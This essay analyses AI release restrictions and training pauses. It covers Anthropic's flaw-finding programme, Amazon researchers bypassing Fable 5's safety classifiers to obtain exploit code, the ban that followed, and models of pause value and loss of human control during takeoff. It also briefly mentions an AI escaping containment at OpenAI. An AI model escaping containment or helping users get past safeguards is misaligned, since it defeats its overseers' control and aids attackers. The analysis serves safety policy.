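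Repairs are slow because a maintainer has to understand each report, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Companies that repair their own code can go faster. Customers of one Anthropic security product used a publicly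 available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Glasswing's harshest critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. The dashboard's figure is 629, perhaps partly because it includes fixes by maintainers who never answered a report. Garrity also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities.

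Some of his other objections are weaker. He takes the sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's own. He also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but that may mean either that the flaws are not very useful to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time. His main point, that Anthropic is finding flaws much faster than anyone is fixing them, still stands.

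A patch also protects only the computers that have installed it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a severe Linux kernel flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported and that attackers could trigger over a network without logging in. Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main Linux distributors, still listed their versions as vulnerable. A security researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and saw what looked like other people scanning for the flaw. This stage can be the most dangerous, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. For the same reason, the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed, and it gives no figure for installation.

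### Opening a model without its most dangerous functions

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests that might help an attacker and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. If the classifiers work, the public received a Mythos-class model without its ability to hack, which allowed the defenders' head start to continue after the release.

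Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need safeguards that it had "yet to develop". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic meant safeguards precise enough to let the public use those capabilities in full for legitimate security work. Fable 5's classifiers don't need that precision because they block most such work. Whether the June release was a reversal therefore depends on how well the classifiers withstand attempts to bypass them. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

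OpenAI's plan to open GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions in steps divides access in a similar way. Its use of another model shows how much a developer can find before opening such functions to others. Hackaday reports that in mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel, and the model produced 948 working methods for turning an ordinary user account into full control of a machine. Each used about $1,279 of computing. During the ten-day run, other contributors patched just over a hundred flaws of this type. OpenAI has begun to report its findings and submit patches, most critical first, but the kernel's developers will need time to deal with them. The tiers protect users only if OpenAI keeps the functions restricted until that work is done.

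Developers usually choose who gets early access, and a tester who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board should choose instead. Neither company has given the choice to such a board, although the US government has had a say in which organisations could use Mythos 5.

Anthropic's hold on general release, which Dario Amodei mentioned on 30 November when he announced the training delay, works differently from these tiers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay affects a more powerful generation of models and leaves the current ones available, so existing users lose nothing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that it came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety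 community. Defenders get extra weeks with the tools they already have. This may suit them well, since maintainers who already have thousands of flaws to repair have little need for a model that finds more.

### Two bans lifted after changes

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

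The ban probably prevented very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders have heard mostly its side because the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. If Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could get it elsewhere throughout the ban. The ban also cut defenders off from Mythos 5. The government let some American organisations use it again on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other partners when the ban ended.

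The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an outside body with technical expertise, had reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI restarted its training in August without such a review. The classifier remained after the ban, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which Anthropic intends to reduce by refining it.

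The promises that Anthropic made along with it may be more useful, because they apply to later models. Anthropic will give government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and reserve computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity, which could help a government tell a minor bypass from one that justifies withdrawing a model. These promises are voluntary, however. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

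Italy had such a law when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023. At the end of March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. In April it published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

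By then, OpenAI had published clearer privacy information, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The right to object outlasted the ban. The age check was weaker because a child could simply click to say they were old enough, and the Garante kept pressing for real verification after it let the service return. The dangers were much smaller than those of a model that can hack, but OpenAI's concessions were better protected than Anthropic's promises because European data protection law still applied after the ban, and the Garante could act again if OpenAI withdrew the concessions.

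### The limit set by imitation

Restricting a model provides protection until a comparable one is freely available, even if a second company builds one in the meantime and restricts it too. The greatest concern is therefore an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

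In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months that December. Lags of that length would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, between July and December 2026. But both estimates date from 2025 and cover general ability, and the lag in hacking skill could be longer or shorter. A restricted model may also be harder to imitate, because rivals cannot train their own models on its answers.

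Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months and that no new ones appear. The share still open after t months is then (1/2)^(t/2). If the developer restricts access for four months, a quarter of the flaws are still open when access widens. If a rival publishes a comparable model after two months, half are still open when attackers can use it, twice as many as the developer planned for.

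Slow installation leaves more flaws open. If users take a month to install each fix, after four months their machines have only the fixes that developers had finished by the end of the third. About 35 percent of the flaws are still open at that point. If a rival's model became available after two months, about 71 percent would still be open.

Faster repair can make up for a shorter head start. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every month, only the planned quarter would be left after two months, just as the rival's model came out. A developer cannot control when a rival publishes, but it can pay for repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In July, the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up patching,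 and industry groups announced at least five projects with similar aims within two months. Maintainers will need this help most after a rival's model has ended the head start, and they will still be able to use it then.

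## How is the lasting value of a temporary pause calculated?

What researchers gain from a training pause is harder to count than the flaws open-source maintainers fix during a head start. Much of it is knowledge, such as a better way to detect misbehaviour, and its worth depends on how much safer it makes models that don't exist yet. Gan has proposed a formula that compares what researchers learn in a month, and the danger this learning can still reduce, with the danger of waiting.

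Gan applies it to a future period of rapid progress called takeoff, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project judges that, at full speed, takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He measures progress with a capability index, F, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. His month 0 is the start of takeoff, so his results do not directly give the value of a pause today.

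### Why a pause has to teach something

Gan combines the state hazard of operating a model and the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one in a single expression:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. S, the stock of safety knowledge, starts at zero, and every increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards.

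Suppose a lab takes twice as long to make the same progress and learns nothing about safety. It spends twice as many months at each level of capability, so its total state hazard doubles. Its total step hazard stays the same because it takes the same steps. Similarly, a pause only postpones the steps, and it adds months of state hazard. If the lab then resumes at its old speed, a pause that adds nothing to S makes catastrophe slightly more likely, so all of the lasting benefit comes from what researchers learn.

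Gan also assumes that the danger rises steeply during takeoff. At full speed, the hazard is 0.0047 a month at the start and 1.20 a month at the end, even after allowing for what the lab learns. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. He chose this shape by assuming that hazard grows exponentially with capability and that half of it is state hazard. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so there are no data to check the shape against.

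### The value of one month

Gan's formula for the value of a month's pause is:

v = mA − w

During a month of pause, researchers gain safety knowledge that removes roughly a fraction m of all later hazard. If the cumulative hazard still ahead is A, that knowledge prevents about mA of it. The model the lab keeps running during the pause has a state hazard of w, so the net cumulative hazard avoided per month of pause is v ≈ mA − w. A pause is worthwhile as long as v is positive.

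At the start of takeoff, m is 0.0861, so a month of research reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard for a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Half of the initial hazard of 0.0047 is state hazard, so w is 0.00235. The value of a one-month pause is therefore 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. The benefit of learning is about fifty times the danger of waiting, because the first models of the takeoff are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later.

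A 12-month pause is worth less than twelve times this amount because each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard, leaving less for later months to remove. Gan accounts for this by converting the pause into effective months, (1 − e^(−12m))/m, which comes to 7.48. Multiplying 7.48 by 0.117 gives 0.875, which reduces cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

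By the same formula, a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.112, while extending an 11-month pause to 12 months reduces it by only 0.043. The gains in the probability of a safe outcome are much closer, at about 3.0 and 2.5 percentage points, because a given reduction in hazard raises that probability more when a safe outcome is already likely.

The calculation assumes that after the pause, the lab progresses through each level of capability at the same speed as it would have without the pause. It also assumes that computing power does not grow during the pause. In practice, computing power would probably grow, and the lab could then develop faster after the pause than before it.

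### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

The 75 and 40 percent figures are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose m so that his model would reproduce them. The fall from one to the other is therefore not independent evidence that pauses work. The 40 percent was a judgment about a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, rather than about a pause. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, which he calls a modelling assumption.

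The answer changes a lot with m. If safety research were half as productive as Gan supposes, the same 12-month pause would leave a 57 percent probability of catastrophe. If research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the probability to nearly 76 percent, because the lab would spend an extra year operating a somewhat dangerous model.

The 75 percent is also well above many other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent. If the full-speed probability were 10 percent, and every hazard were proportionally smaller, the pause would reduce it to about 4 percent, which is still a reduction of more than half, but of 6 percentage points instead of 35.

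The model's result just reflects the two judgments that went into it, so the model is more useful for showing how much the benefit depends on what the lab does during the pause, when the pause starts, and whether the knowledge still applies to later models.

### What the lab does with its computing power

In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A pause frees the 50 percent used for capability research, which the lab can use to serve more customers or do more safety research.

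Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers can learn by studying models already in use. The other half of learning grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research receives. Raising that share from 5 to 55 percent, an elevenfold increase, therefore makes learning only 2.16 times as fast. The table compares three uses of the pause. Gan reports most of the figures, but the value of a month and the final probability for a pause that serves only customers were calculated with his formula.

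| Use of computing power during the pause | Speed of learning | Value of a month at the start | Month after which a pause stops paying | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual | 0.057 | 14.8 | 57 percent |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | Usual | 0.117 | 15.9 | 40 percent |
| The capability share moves to safety research | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | 16.7 | 15 percent |

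The probability after a pause of the same length can thus be 57 or 15 percent, depending on how the lab uses its chips. The AI Futures Project lists, among other options, a pause in which all computing power serves customers. This would be the easiest option for a company to afford, but its researchers would learn the least.

Gan also tested the two extremes assuming that computing power grows and that research returns to its usual share of it after the pause. He tried ten versions of the safety technology, which varied in how productive research was and how long knowledge lasted, and started each pause at its best date. A 12-month pause that moved computing power to safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points. A pause of the same length that moved it only to serving customers lowered the probability by 6 to 17 points.

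Every version of the pause stops being worthwhile near the end of takeoff, because by then the lab is operating a model that is already dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. In this scenario, a developer that waits for unmistakable danger before pausing may have waited too long.

That conclusion depends on the lab still running its newest model during the pause. If the lab could shut the model down, or isolate it well enough that w fell to almost zero, v would be close to mA and a late pause would still help. A late pause is therefore more useful when it also restricts the model's internal use, as OpenAI's did in September 2026.

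### Knowledge that stops working on later models

So far, the calculation has assumed that safety knowledge never goes out of date. But a detector that researchers built for one model may fail on its successor, if the successor represents its thoughts differently or has learned to avoid the warning signs. Gan allows for this with a retained fraction:

retained fraction = e^(−dΔF)

ΔF is the amount by which capability has risen since the researchers gained the knowledge, and d sets how quickly the knowledge loses its value. If d is 0.69, the knowledge keeps half its value over the whole takeoff, in which F rises by 1, and about 71 percent over half the takeoff. Because the loss depends on the increase in capability rather than the time passed, the knowledge loses no value during a pause, when capability does not rise.

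The safety knowledge gained during a pause becomes less useful as AI advances, which is a reason to pause later, when less progress remains. Safety research may also be more productive later, because researchers can study more advanced models and get help from them. But a lab that waits goes through early takeoff without the extra protection of an earlier pause, and it has a more dangerous model in operation when it does pause.

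Gan calculated the best starting date for a pause under four combinations of the two effects. In each case, the pause lasts 12 months and moves the share of computing power used for capability work to safety research, and the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in probability if it starts at the best time |
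|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0.0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0.0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Delaying the pause noticeably lowers the probability of catastrophe only if research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge also fades. The best time to start is then month 9.2, and the probability is about 27 percent instead of 30. If half of the knowledge fades but productivity stays constant, waiting until month 2.1 lowers the probability by only 0.03 percentage points.

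In these four cases, how well the knowledge lasts matters far more than when the pause happens. If half of the knowledge fades, a pause at month 0 loses about 15 points of its benefit, while choosing the best date recovers at most 3. This favours research whose results are likely to carry over to different models, and is a reason to check after each new model whether the older methods still work.

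The best start date depends on how long takeoff lasts. Gan repeated the exercise with a full-speed takeoff of 36 months. If half the knowledge fades, the best start is month 21.3 with constant productivity and month 26.1 with rising productivity. If the knowledge is durable, starting at once is still best. To choose the date well, a developer would have to predict the speed of takeoff and the nature of safety research.

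A pause that greatly reduces the total risk may still leave some months very dangerous. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. Gan's cap is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The pause that lowers the overall probability to 15 percent would break this cap, because the last models of the takeoff would still be too dangerous. The pause would have to last 17.2 months to stay under the cap, but Gan allows only 12 months before a rival catches up.

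### The cost of arriving later

Gan's formula doesn't include what people lose while they wait for better AI. He calculates that loss separately and does not weigh it against the risk. In one plan, the lab gives all its computing power to safety research for 7.5 months, then follows its original path with about 40 percent of its computing power still in safety research. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and an 8 percent probability of catastrophe remains.

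Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a more serious loss, the people who die while waiting for superintelligence. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive today would otherwise live another 40 years on average. Superintelligence could permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would let them live about 1,400 years. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

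If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching now would give people alive today longer lives on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. At a 97 percent risk, the remaining 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about as much as a certain 40 years. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

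The choice is less stark if people can delay the launch while safety work lowers the risk. In the simplest version of his timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

(death rate now − death rate after launch) / (death rate now + rate of safety progress)

An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a constant death rate of 0.025 a year, and 1,400 years to about 0.0007. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is then after a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best time is after about four years, when the risk is 3 percent. If it removes only 1 percent each year, an immediate launch is best, because people would die faster than the odds improved.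 Long delays are therefore best when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

Bostrom's death rate in this version is probably too high for valuing a short delay. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die late in life. Carlsmith puts actual deaths at about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, so for a delay of a year or two, Bostrom's rate gives over three times as many deaths as would occur.

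### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have that system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, because they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. Progress would remain fast for about another year, then slow for several years and eventually almost stop as researchers run out of easier problems.

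For many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, the best policy in his model is to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists and before its full deployment. It can even be best to speed up earlier development, so that researchers reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The remaining assumptions don't change this advice much, though discounting the future and treating people as cautious about risking their lives usually lengthen the pause, while a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it.

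He also considers a decision-maker who does not know how risky the system is but can test it. A riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is then to launch early if the system repeatedly passes and to keep working on it if it fails. Any fixed delay does worse because it does not depend on the results. In this case, some of the pause's value comes from information, and a developer gets that value only if it is willing to extend the pause after bad results.

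Gan's results seem to conflict with Bostrom's advice, partly because the two have different starting points. In two of Gan's four cases it is best to pause at the start of takeoff, and in a third, waiting gains almost nothing. Gan's month 0 is the arrival of an AI that can fully automate software engineering. A pause at that point would already be late by today's standards, and researchers would have a very capable system to study. Gan takes the idea of rising research productivity from Bostrom, and it contributes to the pause starting later in his fourth case.

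Bostrom and Gan differ more on the danger of keeping a finished system. In most of Bostrom's calculations, the undeployed system adds nothing to ordinary mortality during the final pause, but he recommends a shorter pause if systems close to superintelligence make the world more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the last models have such a high state hazard that a pause near the end of takeoff increases the total risk. Bostrom's late pause therefore depends on containing a very capable system while researchers examine it. The September escape at OpenAI, a few weeks after the company had strengthened its containment, is a reason to doubt that developers can yet do this reliably.

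Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. People might find an early pause pointless and then refuse a later one that they needed, or a short moratorium might become permanent. He most favours a leading developer using up its own lead by pausing, because this needs no new enforcement system and is less likely to become permanent.

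### Whose losses count

Gan traces his value-of-a-month condition to a model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighed the background risks humanity faces while it waits against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportional terms, faster than the background hazard rate.

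The background risk to humanity in a given year is much smaller than the risk that any one person dies. Carlsmith uses 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose again that the initial risk from AI is 50 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best time to launch under Binder's condition is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent, after about 38 years, compared with 19 percent and nine years under Bostrom's formula. Both calculations use the same rate of safety progress, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether one counts individual deaths or the loss of humanity's whole future.

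In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom mainly criticises Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today. Haggstrom, a mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking about AI, was shocked that Bostrom mostly favoured rushing ahead, and he finds the narrow focus very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom openly sets future generations aside and leaves the wider question for later work. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown its conclusion. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question first, when policymakers may soon act on the answer.

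Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. Many people care whether humanity continues after they die, and few would accept a 95 percent chance that everyone dies in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years. He would require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

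Leaving out future generations is a serious limitation. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right from the standpoint of all future people if they lowered existential risk. The demand for consent is harder to fit into any of these models because it concerns who may impose a risk, whatever its size. It also applies to delay, since the old and the sick would bear most of the losses from waiting without having agreed to them. Still, a delayed launch can take place later, while extinction is final, and this seems a good reason to require more agreement for launching than for waiting.

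Carlsmith also thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission, but he shows that a delay of some years can be worthwhile whether or not we count them. He compares how much each year of delay reduces AI risk with the danger of waiting that year, which is about 0.75 percent for individuals and 0.1 percent for civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence removed those dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve this easily for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

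Gan's pause passes this test easily, since it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 35 percentage points in a year. That figure depends on the fitted value of m, but a much lower value would also pass. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff still lowers the risk by one percentage point when safety research is only about a twentieth as productive as Gan assumes. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent, research needs to be about an eighth as productive. The case for some delay therefore holds even if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, though the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

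A pause stops being worthwhile when another year of research would lower the risk from AI by less than the danger of waiting that year, even if some risk from AI remains. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand something like formal proof of safety before development resumes. The danger of waiting may also rise during the pause, for example if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

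### Compliance, rivals and the missing measurement

Carlsmith's threshold applies to an ideal pause that everyone obeys and that ends when it should. Gan also assumes that the lab follows the rule for the full period, so his figures don't account for reversal. A lab that broke the rule could continue capability research in secret or describe it as safety research, and Gan acknowledges that capability and safety research are hard to tell apart. Even honest safety work can make models more capable. In a version of his model where a fifth of the computing power for safety research also advances capability, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 percentage points instead of 55, and deliberate cheating could shrink that benefit much more.

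Gan represents the rival as a fixed 12-month limit. A real rival might speed up when it sees an opportunity, join the pause, or steal the leader's model. In Bostrom's timing model, a single decision-maker chooses the launch date for everyone.

Rivals also affect the value of what a company learns. The formula multiplies m by all the hazard ahead, whichever company's models produce it. Suppose three companies each account for a third of the hazard, and one pauses alone and keeps its results secret. Its research then protects only its own models, so a month of its pause is worth about a third of the value calculated with the formula. The company could recover much of the difference by publishing its research, if its rivals used it.

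The largest gap is the value of m, because nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Developers can count repairs, but to turn that count into a value for m, they would also need to know how much each fault added to the chance of catastrophe and how many of the repairs will still protect a stronger model. Until researchers can estimate both, anyone who uses the formula has to choose its most important number by judgment.

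## Does development catch up once a pause is lifted?

Gan's estimate for a 12-month pause leaves out growth in computing power during the pause. That growth could help the lab recover some of the lost time afterwards, but a rival that never paused could catch up in the meantime.

### The overhang argument

Many participants in the 2023 pause debate thought a six-month pause would leave the world worse off, partly because of the overhang. Astral Codex Ten explains that AI improves because researchers find more efficient training methods and chips become faster and cheaper. A pause might slow the research very slightly, since researchers would have fewer big models to test new methods on, but it wouldn't slow the chips at all. When the pause ended, all the companies would rush to use this overhang of six months' better hardware, and AI would advance in one jump instead of gradually. Gradual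 progress seems safer because engineers can find and correct faults in fairly simple models before anyone builds much stronger ones.

The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump when it ends. Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would either need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it or collapse and release the whole overhang at once. Nora Belrose, who argued in the debate that a pause would backfire, expected political pressure to lift it quickly to grow as countries outside the pause caught up, making a gradual restart difficult.

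One reply is that a long ban on training would remove part of companies' reason to buy chips, since they buy them expecting to train and sell better models. They would still need chips to serve customers, and they would probably complete data centres already under construction. A two-week pause would therefore hardly affect investment, while a pause of several years might reduce it a lot, though nobody has measured this effect for AI.

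Ideas may also accumulate more slowly during a pause. Carlsmith expects research on training methods to slow down if a pause significantly reduces work on AI capabilities and the computing power available for experiments. The effect depends on what the pause restricts. OpenAI ran so many experiments during its August pause that its stock of ideas probably grew about as fast as usual. A pause that also restricted experiments would leave a smaller overhang, but it would also delay some safety research.

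A defender of pausing can also accept that progress will jump when the pause ends and argue that the extra time is still worth it. That depends on how much of the delay remains after the jump, what researchers learn in the meantime, and how much danger the faster progress adds.

### How much of a 12-month delay remains

Gan models the speed of research during takeoff as follows:

speed = help from AI × √(computing power used for research)

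Computing power doubles every six months, so if the lab always uses the same share of it for research, the square root of its research computing power doubles every 12 months. The lab's own models also help with the research, and this help grows tenfold during takeoff. The help depends only on how capable the models are, so takeoff requires the same total amount of research work with or without a pause. The lab does this work in 18 months at full speed, but would need about 32 months if its computing power never grew.

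Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start. It resumes with four times as much computing power, so it does research twice as fast as it would have at month 0. Its speed then continues to double every year, and it completes takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18:

finish = 12 × log₂(2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1) = 12 × log₂(3.83) ≈ 23.2 months

The 23.2 is calculated from the model with Gan's catch-up formula for a pause during which computing power keeps growing. It agrees with the 5.2-month delay he reports for the end of takeoff. More than half of the 12-month delay has disappeared by then.

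The delay shrinks gradually. The first improvement after the pause arrives the full 12 months late, but the lab reaches the halfway point of capability only about six months late. It then gets through the second half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. Those are the most dangerous months in Gan's scenario, and the lab has less time during them to notice a problem.

The lab can keep the full 12-month delay if it uses a smaller share of its computing power for research. After a year, one eighth of its computing power equals one half of what it had at the start. If it cuts the research share from one half to one eighth, it develops at its original speed and finishes at month 30. It can use the freed three eighths for safety research or for customers. But somebody has to enforce the lower share for the whole 18 months, so the lab would go from a pause to a cap on research instead of returning to normal.

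The table applies the same equation to other cases. All the figures except the 5.2-month delay and the full delay under the lower research share are calculated from the model.

| Pause | After the pause | Takeoff ends | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Month 18.0 | None |
| 12 months at the start | Research share stays at one half | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 12 months at the start, with computing power doubling only once during the pause | Research share stays at one half | Month 26.4 | 8.4 months |
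| 12 months at the start, with no growth in computing power during the pause | Research share stays at one half | Month 30.0 | 12 months |
| 12 months at the start | Research share falls to one eighth | Month 30.0 | 12 months |
| 12 months, starting at month 12 | Research share stays at one half | Month 27.3 | 9.3 months |

The final delay depends a lot on how investment responds to the pause. If the pause halves the number of doublings in computing power, the delay rises from 5.2 to 8.4 months. Gan assumes that a pause has no effect on the growth of computing power. He also warns that a cap on a lab's research share could speed up this growth, because the lab could buy more chips to restore its speed.

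A lab makes up less of the delay caused by a later pause, because it has less development left. It makes up the largest share of the delay when the pause is short and early. In this scenario, a six-week pause at the start would leave a delay of only about two weeks at the end.

### Is a jump more dangerous than gradual progress?

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, followed by a faster restart, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The lab spends an extra year operating its first AI model, which is fairly safe, and this adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. The faster development afterward removes 0.201, because the lab spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the total risk because the AI model in operation is already too dangerous.

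This result depends on assuming that the step hazard is the same however fast the lab moves. According to the overhang argument, the hazard rises with speed, because people learn from small steps and have less chance to learn when they take those steps quickly. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than in proportion to speed.

A small change to the assumption about step hazard reverses the result. At the end of takeoff, a lab that paused for 12 months at the start is moving 1.35 times as fast as it would have without the pause. It spends about 26 percent less time at that level, so its state hazard falls by 26 percent. State hazard is half of the total at full speed, so the total falls by 13 percent if the step hazard stays the same. But if, for illustration, the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed, the step hazard increases by 35 percent and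 the total rises by about 5 percent.

When safety research does work, catching up has a different drawback, because it gives the lab less time to learn while it develops. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent if a lab moves computing power to safety research during a 12-month pause and then develops at its original speed. The probability is 20 percent if a similar pause starts at month 1.5 and the lab then returns to the full research share. The start dates differ slightly, so the faster restart may not explain the whole gap. Still, 20 percent is far below the 75 percent without a pause, so if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause is worthwhile even if development speeds up afterward.

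In his model, then, the overhang is a stronger objection to a pause in which nobody learns anything than to pausing in general. It is also a reason to plan the restart in advance. A lab could raise its research share in steps and stop at each one to test the new model. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Without a plan for using that computing power, the signatories would have to agree on one while their agreement was breaking down.

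### How soon a rival catches up

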